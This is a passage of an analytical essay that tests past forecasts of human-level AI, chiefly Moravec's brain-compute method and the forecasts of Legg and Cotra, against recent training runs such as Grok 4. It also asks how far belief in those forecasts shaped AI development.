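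Legg did better. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he expected "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He described a system with basic vision, sound processing, language and movement control, almost all of it learned instead of programmed. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities, but had not combined them in one system. In 2022 DeepMind, Legg's company, presented Gato, a single network that played video games, described pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but did not process sound.

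Gato came about ten and a half years after the prediction instead of eight, so progress took roughly 30% longer than Legg expected. Stretching the time to his 2028 date in the same proportion would give about 2033, which is still within his 90% range. One case is not enough to correct a forecast. But Legg named the right abilities and correctly predicted that a machine would learn them, while Moravec got both the order and the method wrong in his schedule.

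In an interview that year, Legg also said that human-level AI might be close once a machine could learn to play a wide range of games from what it saw and heard, and carry its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind soon built systems that learned dozens of video games from the screen, but the best known had to learn each game from scratch. Gato played many games with one network but showed little ability to apply what it had learned in one game to another. Transfer was therefore the important condition, and a reader who ignored it would have expected human-level AI around 2020.

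### Errors that nearly cancelled

Four inputs to Moravec's 1998 forecast turned out differently than he assumed: the price of hardware, the budget, the computation needed for training and the efficiency of algorithms. Grok 4 helps measure these errors because Epoch AI has estimated the size of its training run and the hardware it took. Grok 4 is not a human-level AI, so the comparison starts with what developers could do in mid-2025 and addresses the remaining gap to human-level AI later.

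Moravec's factory computer, at 10^17 operations per second, would cost about $1 million once $1,000 bought the computing power of a brain. If we take the end of 2029 as his date for that and assume that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, $1 million should have bought 1.25 × 10^16 operations per second in mid-2025.

Grok 4's training run averaged 5.7 × 10^19 operations per second on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. At about $50,000 per H100 equivalent, the price at Amazon's New Carlisle site, that machine would cost $5 billion, or $2.6 billion in 1998 dollars. For algorithms, the table uses the 3,400-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. A plus sign marks an error that made AI possible earlier than Moravec's assumption implied. The last column converts each error to years using his 18-month doubling time, so an order of magnitude equals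 five years.

| Input | Moravec's assumption | Grok 4 | Error in orders of magnitude | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap hardware (operations per second for $1,000 in mid-2025) | 1.25 × 10^13 | 2.2 × 10^13 | +0.25 | 1 year earlier |
| Budget for the training computer | $1 million | $2.6 billion | +3.4 | 17 years earlier |
| Training, with the methods of 2012 (operations per second) | 10^17 | 1.9 × 10^23 | −6.3 | 31 years later |
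| Better algorithms since 2012 | no separate allowance | 3,400-fold saving | +3.5 | 18 years earlier |
| Sum | | | +0.9 | 4 to 5 years earlier |

The sum of the errors only reflects that xAI trained Grok 4 four and a half years before the end of 2029, so the sizes of the separate errors are more informative. Three of Moravec's four assumptions were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, but the errors mostly cancelled, leaving a total of less than one order of magnitude. If developers had kept to a $1 million computer, a run of this size would not have been possible until about 2042. Without the better algorithms as well, it would have taken until about 2060.

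The figure for algorithms is the least certain, because it comes from much smaller training runs and stops in 2023, but it does not affect the sum. A larger saving would mean that the methods of 2012 needed correspondingly more computation, so the third and fourth rows would grow together. The price per chip does not affect the sum either. If xAI paid half as much per chip as Amazon, the budget error would shrink and the hardware error would grow by the same amount.

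The errors cancelled partly because an error in one direction tended to cause one in the other. When training turned out to be expensive, developers had a reason to spend more, because they could copy the result for every customer. Large budgets also made some algorithms worth using, such as the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. But this link did not require the errors to match so closely, and Moravec did not foresee it. He had argued that nobody would pay for an expensive machine.

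Grok 4 still fell short of human-level AI by an unknown amount. The next table therefore uses three possible gaps for mid-2025 (100-fold, 10,000-fold and a millionfold) and two rates of closing them. The gaps are in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The faster rate is the 10.7-fold yearly growth that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses. The slower is Moravec's, a doubling every 18 months from cheaper hardware alone.

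| Gap remaining in mid-2025 | Closed at 10.7-fold a year | Closed at an 18-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2027 | 2035 |
| 10,000-fold | 2029 | 2045 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2031 | 2055 |

Moravec's dates of 2038 to 2050 fit a gap of about 300-fold to 80,000-fold at the growth rate he assumed. At the measured rate, they would need a gap of at least thirteen orders of magnitude. Growth will probably slow before then, as budgets and the length of training runs reach their limits. But unless it slows very soon or the gap is enormous, his dates will be too late, even though critics remember him as too optimistic.

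### How many forecasts missed

Admirers of a forecaster remember the forecasts that look good. Albanie presents Moravec's 1976 essay as an early statement of the truth but doesn't mention its prediction that a million dollars would buy the power of a brain by about 1986. Moravec was more candid about his early dates in his 2004 account. One of them was correct by his standard of the time, 10^12 operations per second. In the late 1970s he expected a supercomputer that fast within about twenty years, and the fastest supercomputer of 1997 exceeded that speed.

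A fair count also has to include I. J. Good, who began this way of forecasting. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) revisits the paper in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. In the 1960s, Good thought people would more likely than not build one before the end of the twentieth century. He didn't make his calculation from brain size until 1970, so he fits the list somewhat loosely.

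That makes eight forecasts with a date for human-level AI or something close to it:

- Good in the 1960s, by 2000;
- Moravec in 1978, about 1988;
- Moravec in 1988, 2028;
- Moravec in 1998 and 1999, about 2040;
- Bostrom in 1998, by 2033;
- Kurzweil in 1999, 2029;
- Legg in 2009, about 2028;
- Cotra in 2020, 2053.

The first two predictions have missed and the other six are still open, so nobody on the list has yet been fully right. The single year Legg thought most likely, 2025, has passed. Vinge gave a 25-year range, which is too wide to use here.

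Suppose each of the eight had picked a year at random from the seventy years between 1985 and 2054. Each would have a 10% chance of landing in the seven-year window within three years of the real date, and the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. A single near hit would therefore be no evidence of skill. The dates they actually predicted are also spread out enough that if human-level AI arrives in any year from 2027 to 2043, at least one of them will be within three years of it.

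Several near hits would be harder to explain by luck than one. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, three of the eight forecasts will be within three years of it, and random picks would do that well only about 4% of the time. This figure is only right if the forecasts were independent, but Kurzweil drew on Moravec's work and Legg drew on Kurzweil's. Three forecasts that copy one another's reasoning are closer to one forecast than to three, so the probability of doing this well by luck would rise most of the way to that of a single lucky guess.

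This kind of counting can show only so much, because the forecasters did not pick years at random. Moravec's two failures in the 1970s came from misjudging what a useful computer would cost, and he corrected the mistake in the 1980s with better data. His later forecasts therefore deserve more trust, but anyone who uses them as evidence for the method should still count the earlier failures.

### A more careful version did worse

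If the early forecasts were good because the method was sound, a more careful calculation should have produced a better date. Cotra's 2020 model is the best test. She included training, growing budgets and algorithmic progress, which Moravec had left out. Kurzweil and Legg had done much less calculation than Cotra, but her median date of 2053 was about 25 years later than theirs.

The result fits the table of errors. Moravec left out the compute needed for training, which would have made his date much later, and growth in spending and algorithmic progress, which would each have made it much earlier. Cotra included training compute and most of the growth in spending, but her figure for algorithmic progress was much too low. She therefore corrected only some of the errors that had been cancelling one another, and her date was less accurate than his.

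Alexander is more favourable in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, pointing out that correcting the growth rates for computing power and algorithms would have given Cotra a forecast that looked prescient six years later, and that correcting the rate for algorithms alone would have brought her close. The assumption most open to doubt was that effective compute could describe AI progress, and progress since 2020 has been smooth enough for it to do so. He finds the model's history encouraging for forecasters because its failure came from a number that later researchers could measure.

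Both readings can be true. The framework has held up, but its dates depend so heavily on a few growth rates that no one could have used it in 2020 to tell whether to expect human-level AI in the 2030s or the 2050s. Forecasts of this kind have kept shifting with recent progress. jefftk reports that the AI Futures Project, whose model builds on Cotra's approach, now expects an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, to begin in 2027. The project was responding to evidence that AI is automating AI research, not to any new measurement of the brain.

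### Forecasts that influenced the builders

A person who believes a forecast of AI can make AI arrive sooner by starting a company to build it. Legg formed his view after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company became one of the main centers of research on combining deep learning with reinforcement learning, which Legg had expected to succeed.

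According to Huxiu, members of early internet mailing lists in the 1990s, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Robin Hanson, discussed Moravec's questions about how fast a machine could improve itself. Kurzweil's graphs of accelerating progress drew heavily on Moravec's, and the same circle passed its expectations on to people in Silicon Valley, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The two co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they worried about Google controlling AI through DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014.

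The forecasts helped bring together some of the people and money that are now making them look accurate. This weakens Legg's date as evidence that hardware trends determine when AI arrives, because any success would reflect commitment to building AI as well as foresight.

Belief in the forecasts probably brought the largest training runs forward by a few years, though the effect is hard to estimate. It would have worked mainly through budgets, since believers were willing to pay for large training runs before they had any products to sell. Bigger budgets brought the largest runs forward by nine or ten years in total, but most of the increase in spending followed the success of ChatGPT in late 2022, when investors could see customers paying for AI and no longer needed to believe a forecast.

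The forecasters contributed almost nothing to several of the other causes. Nvidia developed its graphics cards for video games. Hinton and his students kept working on neural networks for their own reasons, while Moravec dismissed them. Google researchers invented the Transformer to improve machine translation. Moravec left public life to build industrial robots because he was tired of travelling to try to persuade people.

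Belief also could not have made a false theory work. If larger models had stopped improving, investors would have stopped paying for them, just as governments cut their support for AI in the 1970s. Moravec's first forecast came at that time and persuaded nobody to build the machine he proposed. Even if somebody had tried, the project would almost certainly have failed with the hardware and algorithms of 1988.

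### The pace of AI and the threshold of the brain

Moravec's forecasts combined two claims that people often accept or reject together. One is that AI improves as researchers get more computing power. The other is that machines will reach human level when they have about as much computing power as a brain.

The evidence for the first claim is good. Cheaper hardware and higher spending account for a little over half of the recent growth in effective compute, measured in doublings, and many of the best algorithms show their value only on large machines. Moravec wrote that AI improves at the pace at which researchers "get access to faster hardware", which covers both cheaper chips and higher spending. His forecast counted only the falling price, so the dates he calculated were less sound than the theory behind them.

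The claim that computing power sets the pace of progress fails in robotics, Moravec's own field. Robot developers can buy the same chips as developers of language models, but they have no training data comparable to the internet's supply of text. Computing power set the pace where data was plentiful, and progress also depended on algorithms that researchers had to find. The claim is best understood as a strong tendency, which forecasters can use if they also track data and methods.

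The second claim, that the brain's capacity marks a threshold, has much less support. If it did, AI should have changed when computers crossed it. AI did not change noticeably when record supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in 2005, or because home computers later passed it. Comparing training runs with the computation a human brain does in a lifetime gives more interesting dates, between 2020 and 2025, but models improved smoothly throughout that period. Yudkowsky's objection to the threshold therefore holds, though it doesn't apply to the claim about pace.

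If the first human-level AI runs on about 10^14 operations per second, matching an early prediction, that would also be weak evidence that the prediction's reasoning was sound. Developers choose a model's size partly by what customers will pay to run it, so the figure would reflect the price of chips as well as how much computation thinking requires.

The brain estimate was still useful for showing that AI researchers needed much more powerful computers, which Moravec cared about more than predicting the date. McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough, and joked that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins instead. Moravec's first estimate of the brain was a million times what those computers could do. Even if it had been a thousand times too high, the computers would still have been a thousand times too slow. His argument therefore only required an estimate that was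 right to within a few orders of magnitude. Predicting a year required far more precision, because the range of estimates from 10^12 to 10^17 is equivalent to 25 years of progress at an 18-month doubling time.
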